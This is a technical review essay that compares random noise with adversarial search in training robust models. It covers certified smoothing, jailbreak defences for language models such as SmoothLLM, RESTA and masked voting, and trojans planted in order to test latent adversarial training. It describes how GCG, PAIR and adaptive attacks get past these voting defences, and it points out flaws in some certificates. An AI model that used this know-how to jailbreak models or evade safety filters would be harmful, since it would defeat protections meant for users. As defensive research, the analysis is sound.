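If the vote already gives a worst-case guarantee, adversarial training might seem unnecessary. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, tested this by keeping the noise, the vote and the certificate, and changing where training puts the noise. Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy copies of the original image. Salman and colleagues first searched for an image $\hat x$ nearby that does the most damage to the smoothed classifier, then trained on noisy copies of $\hat x$:

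$$\hat x=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\Big(-\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[F(x'+z)_y\big]\Big),$$

where $F(\cdot)_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The search estimates the average from a few noisy copies at each step.

The best certified accuracies on ImageNet were:

| Radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 15% | 12% | 9% |
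| Noise around searched images | 56% | 45% | 38% | 28% | 26% | 20% | 17% |
| Gain from search (points) | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 8 |

On CIFAR-10, the gain in certified accuracy was 11 to 16 points at every radius from 0.25 to 2.25. Noise alone therefore reaches most of the certified accuracy at small radii and about half at the largest. The certificate is the same for both methods, so Salman and colleagues attribute the gain to better base classifiers.

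These figures flatter the search somewhat. For each radius the table gives the best of 24 searched ImageNet models but the best of only three noise-only ones, and with 500 test images each figure has a standard error of about two points. Their full results also allow a comparison at one noise level. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies with $\sigma=1.00$, where radius 0 means ordinary accuracy:

| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
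|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 47% | 22% | 10% |
| Two PGD steps, budget 0.25 | 50% | 22% | 10% |
| Two PGD steps, budget 2.0 | 43% | 25% | 12% |
| Ten search steps, eight noisy copies per step, budget 2.0 | 46% | 30% | 18% |

Search made no difference at the two certified radii when its budget was much smaller than the noise. With a larger budget, a short search gained two or three points and a thorough search gained eight. Training with the thorough search takes 88 forward and backward passes per image (ten steps of eight copies, plus eight for the weight update), compared with one for noise training. The thorough search was also less stable, and a few of the longer runs collapsed to about 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten classes.

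The search also has to target the smoothed classifier. Salman and colleagues tried ordinary adversarial training, which looks for images that fool the base classifier in a single pass, with and without Gaussian noise added afterwards. Both versions gave lower certified accuracy than searching against the smoothed classifier. Cohen and colleagues had earlier attacked the average loss over noisy copies, instead of the loss of the average prediction over those copies, and found the attack ineffective.

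A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness, so the noise-only models might have been as robust as the searched models but harder to certify. Salman and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by attacking the noise-only models directly. Their accuracy under attack was lower than the searched models' certified accuracy, so the searched models were in fact more robust.

### Random characters and a vote

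Smoothing doesn't require Gaussian noise, which has no direct equivalent for characters or tokens. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) presents a general form that works with any random perturbation, provided the defender can measure how much the distributions of random copies of two inputs differ.

*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for language models that perturbs characters in the prompt and involves no training. SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the prompt and changes a percentage $q$ of the characters in each, by inserting random characters, swapping existing ones for random ones or overwriting a consecutive patch. The model answers every copy, a judge marks each answer as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns one of the answers from the majority side.

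The defence works against GCG because GCG's suffixes are brittle. On the open-weight models Vicuna and Llama 2, changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce attack success to below 1%. Even using two copies of the prompt, which takes one extra query, improved robustness by a factor of up to 20.

Robey and colleagues also derive a certificate, but it is a different kind of guarantee from Cohen and colleagues'. It assumes that the attacker's suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak always fails once $k$ or more of the suffix's characters have changed. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that one perturbed copy has at least that many changes in the suffix. The chance that the vote blocks the attack is then

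$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

The arithmetic is correct, but the guarantee depends on an assumption about the attack rather than the model. It does not cover an attacker who finds a more robust suffix, whereas Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers every perturbation within the radius.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it rarely holds exactly. Attack success fell exponentially as more characters changed but levelled off above zero. For random swaps on Llama 2, the fitted success rate after $k$ changes is $0.292e^{-0.376k}+0.013$, which is about 4% after six changes and never falls below 1.3%. The paper replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack with at least $k$ changed characters succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

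In the main example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM swaps 24. At least six of the swaps land in the suffix about 97% of the time. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, each copy has about a 93% chance of being harmless, and a vote of ten copies almost never fails. But this calculation assumes that every suffix has the same 5% chance of surviving. If the 5% instead came from a few suffixes that survive almost any change, the vote would fail against those suffixes nearly every time.

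Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a repair step. Their defence disrupts each copy at random, then tidies it by a method such as spell-checking, paraphrasing or translation before the model answers. The aim is to avoid feeding the model garbled text, which it has rarely seen and may handle unpredictably. They show that any such vote blocks an attack with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if a single copy produces a refusal with probability

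$$\alpha\ge\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac1\varepsilon}.$$

For 95% protection with ten copies, the bound requires $\alpha$ to be at least 89%. An exact binomial calculation requires only about 70%, so the bound is cautious. But $\alpha$ again depends on the attack, and an attacker will try to lower it. To guarantee a high $\alpha$, Lin and colleagues assume that refusals rise at least in proportion to the amount of disruption. They call the rate a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a quantity can change and can't guarantee that it rises. The guarantee claimed in the title therefore depends on an assumption about how attacks respond to disruption.

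### Noise on the embeddings

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* introduces RESTA (randomized embedding smoothing and token aggregation), which adds noise to embeddings instead of characters. RESTA makes ten noisy copies of the user's part of the prompt and leaves the system prompt and chat template unchanged. The model predicts a next token from each copy, and RESTA appends the most common prediction to all ten. After 20 tokens, the model continues without noise from the original prompt and those 20 tokens. This relies on the idea that a reply that opens with a refusal usually remains one. The method needs little extra computation and no judge, but it has no noise to disrupt an attack that makes the model comply after the twentieth token.

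The paper tries four kinds of noise, and its main results against GCG and PAIR use one that changes the length of each embedding but not its direction. This is meant to preserve meaning, but it rules out a certificate like Cohen and colleagues', which needs noise in every direction. Replacing one token with another changes the direction of the embedding, and noise that changes only the length can't reproduce that.

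On Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B, RESTA generally balanced blocking attacks and following ordinary instructions better than SmoothLLM did. A control that kept the token-by-token vote but changed random characters instead of embeddings had a relatively poor balance, so the advantage doesn't come from the voting alone. All the attacks were ready-made prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, so none had been adapted to the noise.

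### Training on randomly masked prompts

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest text counterpart to Cohen and colleagues' recipe, with noise in both training and voting. Its method, Certified Semantic Smoothing (CSS), hides a random selection of the user's tokens from the model in each copy of the prompt, then takes a vote on whether to refuse. CSS hides tokens by blocking attention to them, so the remaining tokens keep their positions.

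Models trained on complete prompts do badly when many words are missing, so the second part of the method, Noise-Augmented Alignment Tuning (NAAT), fine-tunes the model on masked prompts paired with the correct safety label or refusal. The share of visible tokens varies at random during training. NAAT is noise training with masks instead of Gaussian vectors, and it does not search for the most harmful mask.

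Cheng and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with these results:

| Defence | GCG success | Accuracy on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 96.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 3.5% | 74.3% |
| CSS and NAAT, 70% of tokens kept | 1.2% | 94.1% |
| CSS and NAAT, 50% kept | 0.5% | 86.5% |
| CSS and NAAT, 30% kept | 0.1% | 68.2% |

SmoothLLM, which requires no training, lowers the attack success rate from 84.2% to 3.5%, and the new method lowers it to 1.2%. The two differ more in usefulness, where the new method scores 94.1% and SmoothLLM 74.3%. That comparison is hard to interpret because the paper describes the accuracy measure as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but elsewhere reports an MMLU score of 67.9% for the same 70% setting.

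Cheng and colleagues report no results for the tuning or the masked vote alone, so their results can't show whether noise training made the model itself more robust. They also don't report a model tuned on the same safety examples without masking. That comparison could matter a great deal, because plain refusal training alone stopped most GCG attacks in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment.

### A certificate for random masking

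Random masking does allow a guarantee against every attack of a limited size, and the calculation needs only counting. Suppose that the user's prompt has $n$ tokens, that each copy keeps $k$ of them at random, and that an attacker replaces $r$ tokens. A copy that happens to keep none of the replaced tokens is the same as before, so the model gives the same answer. The chance of this is

$$\rho_r=\binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

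Only the other copies, a share $1-\rho_r$, can change their votes. If a share $p$ voted to refuse before the attack, at least $p-(1-\rho_r)$ still do. Refusal is certain to keep its majority if

$$p>\frac12+(1-\rho_r).$$

For a prompt of 20 tokens with 5 kept in each copy, this gives:

| Replaced tokens | Copies that include a replaced token | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | more than 75% |
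| 2 | 44.7% | more than 94.7% |
| 3 | 60.1% | more than 110%, so impossible |

The defender also has to estimate $p$ from a sample. To be 99.9% confident that $p$ exceeds 75%, the defender needs at least 25 copies, all voting to refuse. To be equally confident that $p$ exceeds 94.7%, the defender needs at least 128.

Cheng and colleagues state a weaker condition in their theorem, using the margin between the two vote shares, $2p-1$. In the appendix, they correctly derive $2p-1>2(1-\rho_r)$, which is the bound above, but then claim to have reached the theorem's condition, $2p-1>1-2\rho_r$, whose right-hand side is smaller by 1. The weaker version also appears in the main text as inequality (3) and in the certification algorithm, although a later proposition in the appendix uses the correct form.

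The weaker condition would certify prompts that are not safe. In the example with 20 tokens, suppose that 60% of copies vote to refuse and the attacker replaces one token. The printed condition requires only $p>25\%$, so it is satisfied. But if every copy that includes the replaced token switches from refusing to complying, the refusal share falls to 35% and the attack succeeds.

This undermines the paper's certified figures. At the recommended setting, each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, so a single replaced token appears in 70% of the copies. The correct bound would then require 120% of the votes, so it can't certify anything. The same is true whenever copies keep half or more of the tokens. The paper reports an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against GCG at this setting, but even its own weaker condition can certify at most seven tokens with 100,000 sampled copies and 99.9% confidence.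 If copies keep only 10% of the tokens, the correct bound could certify up to six replacements in a long prompt, but the paper's MMLU score falls to 34.2%. The error doesn't affect the measured attack success rates, which don't depend on the certificate.

Even a correct certificate of this kind applies to the majority vote, not to the tuned weights. If the same model is run once on the whole prompt, its input includes every replaced token, so $\rho_r$ is zero and there is no guarantee. The certificate also covers only small edits. Replacing one or two words in a 20-word request is a much weaker attack than adding a GCG suffix of about 20 tokens or having PAIR reword the entire request. Cheng and colleagues count insertions among the edits they cover, but their proof compares prompts position by position, and one inserted token can shift every token after it.

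### Attacks that adapt to the vote

For attacks beyond the certified size, the evidence has to come from adaptive attacks. These need special care because a random defence behaves differently on every try. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports an encouraging early result for SmoothLLM, in which a version of GCG designed with the defence in mind did no better than the ordinary one. This is fairly weak evidence, because GCG needs gradients and random character changes don't provide any. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that an attacker could get around the lack of gradients with a substitute model, and their own certificate assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt.

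Attacks that write fluent prompts need no gradients and contain no brittle suffix. SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR, one such attack, on Vicuna and GPT-4. *CCJA* (2025), which introduces another, found that SmoothLLM copes well with GCG but struggles with coherent jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues let PAIR adapt to the defences. It succeeded against SmoothLLM on 8% to 60% of requests, depending on the model, and against the best version of their own defence on 2% to 22%. Their defence, a vote with a repair step, did better than SmoothLLM on all four models, though they ran the test themselves and had a reason to want that result.

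Besides GCG, Cheng and colleagues tested CSS against TAP, which like PAIR needs no access to the model's weights, and AutoDAN, which evolves fluent prompts with a genetic algorithm. With 70% of tokens kept, CSS held both to 1.5% or less. The CSS results are harder to interpret, though, because Cheng and colleagues don't say whether the attacks optimized their prompts against the masked copies and the vote or against the undefended model. If it was the undefended model, the 1.2% for GCG would measure how well prompts made for that model work on the defended one, and an attacker who knew about the vote might do considerably better.

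## Noise in ordinary fine-tuning: NEFTune and R3F

Cheng and colleagues used noise in fine-tuning to prepare a model for a vote over masked prompts. Other researchers, who use no vote and aren't defending against an attacker, add noise because it often makes the fine-tuned model better at its task. In this setting, researchers have directly replaced an adversarial search with random noise and published scores for both.

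### The adversarial methods

Noise lost the first comparison on text. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed the word embeddings of a small recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They offered the method only as a way to improve accuracy on new examples, since an attacker presumably can't reach the embeddings. One version searched for the perturbation that most raised the loss on the correct label. The other, virtual adversarial training, searched for the one that most changed the output distribution. This needs no label, so it could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Each version had a noise control, with these error rates on 25,000 test reviews:

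| Perturbation | Raising the loss on the label | Changing the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.39% | 7.39% |
| Random | 7.20% | 6.78% |
| Searched | 6.21% | 5.91% |

Noise gave about 16% of the adversarial gain in the first column and 41% in the second. A penalty on output change has no slope at the original input, which should narrow the gap between noise and adversarial perturbation, but the unlabelled reviews may also explain part of the difference between the columns. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) later found the same ranking on another task, with scores of 39.21 for no perturbation, 39.90 for random and 42.28 for adversarial.

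In 2019 two methods brought the search to pretrained transformers. Both used GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, ran PGD on the embeddings. Ordinary adversarial training updates the weights using only the final perturbation, but FreeLB averages over every perturbation along the way:

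$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\ell(\theta;x+\delta_t,y)\Big].$$

The first perturbation, $\delta_0$, is random, and each later one adds a gradient ascent step. With $K=3$, a third of each weight update therefore comes from random noise. FreeLB improved accuracy on clean text, whereas adversarial training usually lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, kept the ordinary loss on the clean input and added a penalty for the largest nearby change in output:

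$$\ell(\theta;x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}_S\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output distribution, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\mathrm{KL}_S$ is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two distributions in both directions. The limit $\epsilon$ applies to each number in the embeddings separately. SMART also has a proximal term, which discourages any single update from changing the model's outputs much.

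### R3F removes the search

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, kept SMART's penalty and replaced the maximum with one random draw:

$$\ell(\theta;x,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_S\big(f(x),f(x+z)\big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)\ \text{or}\ z\sim\mathcal{U}(-\sigma,\sigma).$$

R3F stands for robust representations through regularized fine-tuning. It uses Gaussian noise of the same scale as SMART, which starts its search for an adversarial perturbation from noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$, but it omits SMART's single gradient step. Its penalty is also close to the random control that Miyato and colleagues had tried for virtual adversarial training four years earlier.

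Aghajanyan and colleagues compare costs by counting a backward pass as two forward passes, with $S$ as the number of search steps:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| R3F | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| SMART or FreeLB | $1+S$ | $1+S$ | $3+3S$ |

SMART needs 6 units of compute with one search step and 12 with three, compared with 4 for R3F. The figure for R3F is a little low. If gradients flow through both outputs in the penalty, as the formula implies, the backward pass takes twice the compute and R3F needs 6 units. The same correction raises one-step SMART to 9, so R3F would still need a third less compute.

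In the main test, Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large (356 million parameters) with ten random seeds per task. The headline comparison is uneven because R3F's score is the best of ten seeds, while the SMART and FreeLB scores are copied from those methods' papers, and the FreeLB scores are medians of five runs. Aghajanyan and colleagues also report medians for ten runs of their own, including runs of SMART. The table below compares these with Zhu and colleagues' medians for FreeLB. "Standard" is an improved recipe with longer training and a corrected optimizer.

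| GLUE task | Standard | FreeLB | SMART | R3F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 90.8 | 90.6 | 90.9 | 91.1 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 92.1 | 92.6 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
| RTE (inference, small) | 87.4 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 88.4 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 92.5 | 95.0 | 94.8 | 95.1 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 89.1 | 91.4 | 83.9 | 91.2 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 68.4 | 71.1 | 69.4 | 70.6 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 96.9 | 96.8 | 96.6 | 96.2 |
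| Average | 88.2 | 89.4 | 88.1 | 89.2 |

R3F beats SMART on five of the seven tasks, but nearly all of its lead in the average comes from MRPC. Without that task, R3F averages 88.9 and SMART averages 88.8. SMART's median of 83.9 on MRPC is below standard fine-tuning and well below the 89.2 that Jiang and colleagues reported, so something may have gone wrong in those runs. R3F beats FreeLB on three tasks and trails it on four. These results suggest that noise matched adversarial search with less computation, but did not clearly beat it.

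SMART's largest advantage was on RTE, where its published score was 92.0 and R3F's best was 88.5, a difference of about ten sentence pairs out of 277. Their medians differ by only three pairs. The adversarial search may not explain even this small gap, because R3F also drops SMART's proximal term. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment on the smaller BERT-base, both parts of SMART together raised RTE accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%. Accuracy was 70.8% without the adversarial penalty and 71.2% without the proximal term, so either part alone produced nearly the whole gain. Jiang and colleagues did not test random noise in place of the search.

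The match may also arise because the perturbations are so small that the penalty barely affects the loss. For small Gaussian noise, R3F's penalty is about $\lambda\sigma^2$ times the mean squared length of the gradient of the log-probabilities. With $\sigma=10^{-5}$ and $\lambda=1$, that gradient would need a length of about 10,000 for the penalty to add just 0.01 to the loss. With a gradient that long, moving the embeddings by 0.001 could shift a log-probability by 10.

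Fine-tuning also uses dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the activations in each pass. Unless both of R3F's passes switch off the same activations, dropout probably changes the output far more than the noise does, and the penalty mainly measures the effect of dropout. Zhu and colleagues found that keeping the same activations switched off throughout FreeLB's search raised its median score from 87.1 to 88.1 on RTE and from 69.3 to 71.1 on CoLA. Running R3F with $\sigma=0$ would test whether the noise contributes to its scores. If the scores stayed the same, noise would have matched search only because neither perturbation was large enough to affect them.

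### Representational collapse

Aghajanyan and colleagues explain R3F's gains by a reduction in representational collapse, which they define as the loss of general-purpose information from a pretrained model's representations during fine-tuning. For example, a model fine-tuned to detect sentiment may lose distinctions useful for judging paraphrases.

"Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" tested whether a fine-tuned model's representations keep information useful for other tasks. RoBERTa was fine-tuned on SST-2 and frozen, and then only a new linear layer was trained on each of six other GLUE tasks. On every task the best method was either R3F or R4F, a variant that also limits how sharply the final classifier can respond to changes in its input. Both consistently beat SMART.

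Other researchers later tested R3F and did not reproduce this advantage over standard fine-tuning. In *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT-large on 13 tasks. R3F did better than standard fine-tuning on six, worse on five and the same on two. Training on embeddings with Gaussian noise, without penalizing changes in the output, beat R3F on 11 of the 13. In their version of the frozen-model test, standard fine-tuning averaged 39.4, R3F 38.5 and plain noise 41.7.

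Razdaibiedina and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which scored up to 48.1, and they used one learning rate for every method in the main comparison. They also left out SMART and FreeLB, saying that R3F had already outperformed them. Their results therefore cast doubt on R3F's particular penalty but can't show whether an adversarial search would have done better than noise.

### NEFTune

NEFTune (noisy embedding instruction fine-tuning) is simpler than R3F, as it has no second pass and no penalty. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, fine-tuned language models on instructions paired with good answers, and added fresh noise to the embeddings $X$ at every step:

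$$X'=X+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\,u,\qquad u_{ij}\sim\mathcal{U}(-1,1),$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens, $d$ is the number of dimensions in each embedding and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 has a mean square of $1/3$, so the squared length of $u$ averages $Ld/3$. Multiplying this by $\alpha^2/(Ld)$ cancels the length and the dimension:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X'-X\|^2=\frac{\alpha^2}{3},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\|X'-X\|\approx\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt3}\approx\frac{\alpha}{1.73}.$$

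With $\alpha=5$, the total noise has a length of about 2.9 in every training example. This noise is spread across the tokens, so each token's share has a length of about 0.41 in a 50-token example and 0.13 in a 512-token one. The scaling rule comes from FreeLB, whose search starts from random noise of the same form and then takes gradient steps, which NEFTune in effect omits.

Jain and colleagues measured quality mainly with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, Text-Davinci-003. The table gives the share of comparisons won by LLaMA-2-7B after fine-tuning on four data sets, and the average length of its answers:

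| Training data | Wins without noise | Wins with noise | Characters without noise | Characters with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.79% | 64.69% | 375 | 1,062 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.34% | 79.60% | 864 | 1,403 |
| ShareGPT | 68.74% | 76.28% | 1,011 | 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.00% | 70.61% | 1,101 | 1,694 |

The often-quoted 35-point rise on Alpaca is an outlier, since the other gains are between seven and ten points. It also depends on the judge. When ChatGPT judged the same two models, the win rate rose by 14 points, from 48.26% to 62.55%. For each data set, Jain and colleagues tried three noise strengths and reported the one that scored best on AlpacaEval with ChatGPT as judge, and this selection slightly favours noise.

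NEFTune made answers longer on every data set, almost tripling their length on Alpaca, and AlpacaEval tends to reward long answers. Two controls on LLaMA-1 tested whether length explained the gain. Asking the ordinary Alpaca model for a long and comprehensive response raised its win rate from 32.36% to 48.01%, compared with 61.99% for NEFTune. This recovered about half of the gain, but the answers averaged only 621 characters against NEFTune's 1,058. Forcing the ordinary model to write at least 250 tokens produced answers about as long as NEFTune's, but a win rate of only 38.58%. A model forced to continue after it would have stopped may pad its answer, so neither control fully separates length from quality.

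Other evidence suggests that NEFTune does more than lengthen answers. Gaussian noise produced longer answers than uniform noise but slightly lower win rates. In a blind comparison of 140 answer pairs, the researchers preferred the NEFTune answer in 88 cases and the one from ordinary fine-tuning in 30, with 22 draws. Scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness hardly changed.

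Jain and colleagues think noise reduces overfitting. On Alpaca, the noise-trained model had a higher loss on its own training data but a slightly lower loss on Evol-Instruct, and it copied less of the wording of the training answers. They say they have no conclusive explanation for why the method works.

The NEFTune paper also compares random noise with FreeLB, which searches for adversarial perturbations. LLaMA-1-7B, fine-tuned on Evol-Instruct, won 62.30% of comparisons without perturbation, 63.48% with FreeLB and 67.45% with NEFTune, even though the researchers had tuned FreeLB's settings. The comparison used one model and one data set, and with 805 instructions each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. It is therefore modest evidence that noise works better than adversarial search, but the search showed no advantage over noise.

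The gains were smaller when Jain and colleagues used QLoRA, which trains small add-on matrices on top of a compressed model instead of training all the weights. For a 30-billion-parameter model trained on Alpaca, the win rate rose from 41.06% to at most 43.11%. There is little evidence from other groups. *Beyond Fine-tuning* (2024) tried NEFTune on clinical language models and found that $\alpha=5$ worked best among the strengths it tested. However, its formula puts $\alpha$ inside the square root, which would make the noise less than half as large as NEFTune's at $\alpha=5$.

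### From clean quality to safety

All these results measure clean quality, where lower sensitivity to typical small disturbances may be enough. A jailbreak attacker looks for the exceptions.

Zhu and colleagues found that clean performance and robustness can move in opposite directions. They attacked fine-tuned RoBERTa models with 2,000 PGD steps in embedding space and recorded how much the loss could rise. On CoLA, training with ordinary PGD raised the clean score from 69.9 to 70.8, but the median worst-case rise in loss became about 20 times larger. On MRPC, FreeLB cut the worst-case rise by almost two-thirds, while clean accuracy fell slightly, from 91.7% to 91.2%. R3F's similar GLUE scores are therefore weak evidence of whether it would withstand the same attack. Neither Aghajanyan and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues ran such an attack.

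The reduction in overfitting is the finding most likely to carry over to safety. Developers often have only a few thousand refusal examples, and a model that learns their exact wording may fail to refuse the same request in different words. Adding noise can discourage this with little extra computation. But Jain and colleagues also suggest that NEFTune preserves more of the original model's behaviour, which could be a drawback when that model readily answers dangerous requests. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-Chat, which already had safety training, on Evol-Instruct. Noise raised its win rate from 74.44% to 81.74%, but they warn that the further tuning may have weakened its ability to avoid toxic output. They did not rigorously test its refusals.

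A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no test of NEFTune or R3F on refusal or jailbreak rates. If noise helps, it is more likely to help against PAIR than against GCG, because PAIR succeeded more often after Sheshadri and colleagues' plain refusal training. That might happen if the model had learned the wording of its training requests too closely.

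## Random noise against gradient search in the hidden layers

NEFTune and R3F add noise at the embeddings to improve scores on ordinary tasks. Casper and colleagues compared noise with search in the hidden layers, and tested failures developers would want to prevent. They fine-tuned an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model using latent adversarial training (LAT), adversarial training on the input, and random latent perturbations of the same norm as those in LAT. LAT clearly beat noise on images, but its advantage on text was partial or hard to establish. The experiment did not include jailbreaks.

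### The design of the comparison

LAT has the same min-max objective as adversarial training on the input, but it perturbs the activations at one hidden layer instead of the input. Random noise training adds a random perturbation at that layer instead of searching for one. Adversarial training on the input searches for a perturbation of the pixels or, for text, of the embeddings, so none of the methods trained on adversarial text.

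The search in this version of LAT is untargeted: it raises the loss on the correct output without aiming at any particular wrong one. Sheshadri and colleagues, who later developed a targeted version, describe the resulting robustness as generic because the search uses no information about specific failures.

In each experiment, Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned the network on poisoned data to plant eight trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They then fine-tuned it on clean data with one of the three methods. The clean data contained no triggers, so the trojans stood in for failures that a developer doesn't know about. Throughout this second stage, they tracked performance on clean data, robustness to kinds of attack absent from training, and how well the trojans survived.

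No arm of the experiment ran the second stage without a perturbation. Fine-tuning on clean data may weaken a trojan or change robustness by itself, and the results for noise include any such effect. The difference between LAT and noise still isolates the effect of the gradient search, but the experiment can't show how much the noise itself contributed. Runs with a very small perturbation would approximate an arm with no perturbation.

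Casper and colleagues trained each method with several perturbation budgets, evaluated many checkpoints (saved versions of the network) from each run, and compared Pareto frontiers. A checkpoint is on the frontier if no other checkpoint matches or beats it on both clean performance and robustness. This comparison is fair to methods that trade one for the other, and it tests noise at several strengths. But a frontier keeps only the best checkpoints, which favours methods with more variable results. If two methods had the same average score but standard deviations of one and three points across checkpoints, the best of 20 checkpoints would typically be about 1.9 points above average for the steadier method and 5.6 points for the other. Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable than input adversarial training and harder to configure, so some of LAT's advantage may come from this selection.

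They also chose the layer by trying many and picking one with high clean and robust performance. The appendix reports this sweep for LAT on the text classifier, with the budget set to a fixed proportion of the activations' norm so that layers were comparable. It reports no sweep for noise. The best layer for a searched perturbation may not be the best for a random one, in which case a noise arm that uses LAT's layer is at a disadvantage.

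Two other details affect how well the perturbations match. Casper and colleagues clipped the attacked activations to the range of the undisturbed activations in the same batch, which can shorten a perturbation by different amounts depending on its direction. They also tried measuring size relative to each neuron's normal variation, so that neurons that vary more receive larger perturbations. A fixed amount of noise might overwhelm the signal in a neuron that varies little and be negligible in one that varies a lot, so this scaling could have helped random noise training. The scaling made no clear difference to any of the methods.

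### Image classification

The image classifier was ResNet-50, a convolutional network fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs. Casper and colleagues planted four trojans that respond to a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and four that respond to a natural feature already present in some photographs. Each trigger made the network give one randomly chosen wrong label. The second stage was one pass through the clean training set. They tested robustness with 18 kinds of attack, leaving out FGSM and PGD because these resemble the attacks used in training.

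LAT checkpoints made up the entire frontier in the tests with the 18 attacks, the patch trojans and the natural-feature trojans. For every noise-trained checkpoint, some LAT checkpoint did at least as well on both measures. This was the experiment's clearest advantage for search over noise.

The size of the gap between LAT and random noise is harder to judge, because Casper and colleagues report areas under the frontiers only for LAT against input adversarial training and show the noise results as points in scatter plots. LAT improved the area by 68% more than input adversarial training did on the new attacks and on patch trojans, and by 1.5% more on natural-feature trojans. Input adversarial training is a poor baseline for the new attacks, though, because it usually made the network less robust to them.

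The choice of layer made this task especially hard for noise. LAT perturbed the output of the last residual block, which for a photograph of the usual size consists of 2,048 numbers at each of 49 positions. After that, ResNet-50 only averages over the positions and applies one linear layer. Independent noise at 49 positions mostly cancels in the average, whereas a searched perturbation can push a channel the same way at every position. This makes the noise seven times weaker by comparison, and its random direction across the 2,048 channels costs another factor of about 45. At equal length, noise therefore has about 1/317 of the first-order effect of a searched perturbation. (The estimate ignores clipping, which could cut off negative noise wherever an activation is already zero.)

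At this layer, noise also loses its main advantage over PGD, which is that it needs less compute. Each PGD step repeats only the averaging and the final linear layer, so a search of ten or more steps adds little compute to a training run that must pass through the whole network anyway.

### Text classification

For text classification, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer transformer, to detect passages in which someone gets hurt. They used a dataset that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had built to study how reliable a classifier could become when mistakes have serious consequences. They tested robustness on passages that people had written to fool such classifiers.

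The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen injurious passage a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. LAT and noise both perturb a chosen layer, and LAT did best at layer 3.

LAT's lead was much smaller on text than on images. Its gain in area was 1.1% greater than embedding adversarial training's on the human-written attacks and 1.0% greater on the trojans. LAT no longer made up the whole of each frontier. It did best in the middle, where clean performance and robustness are most evenly balanced, but it did not always beat embedding adversarial training or noise. A developer who cared mostly about clean performance or mostly about robustness might have done as well without LAT.

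LAT's lead of about 1% over random noise is small enough for the choice of layer to matter. Layer 3 did best in a sweep that used the same classification test as the main comparison, which gave LAT an advantage. The sweep averaged three training runs per layer and found fairly good results at most early layers, which suggests that layer 3's result was not just luck. But if luck explains some of its lead over neighbouring layers, it also raised LAT's score in the comparison with noise.

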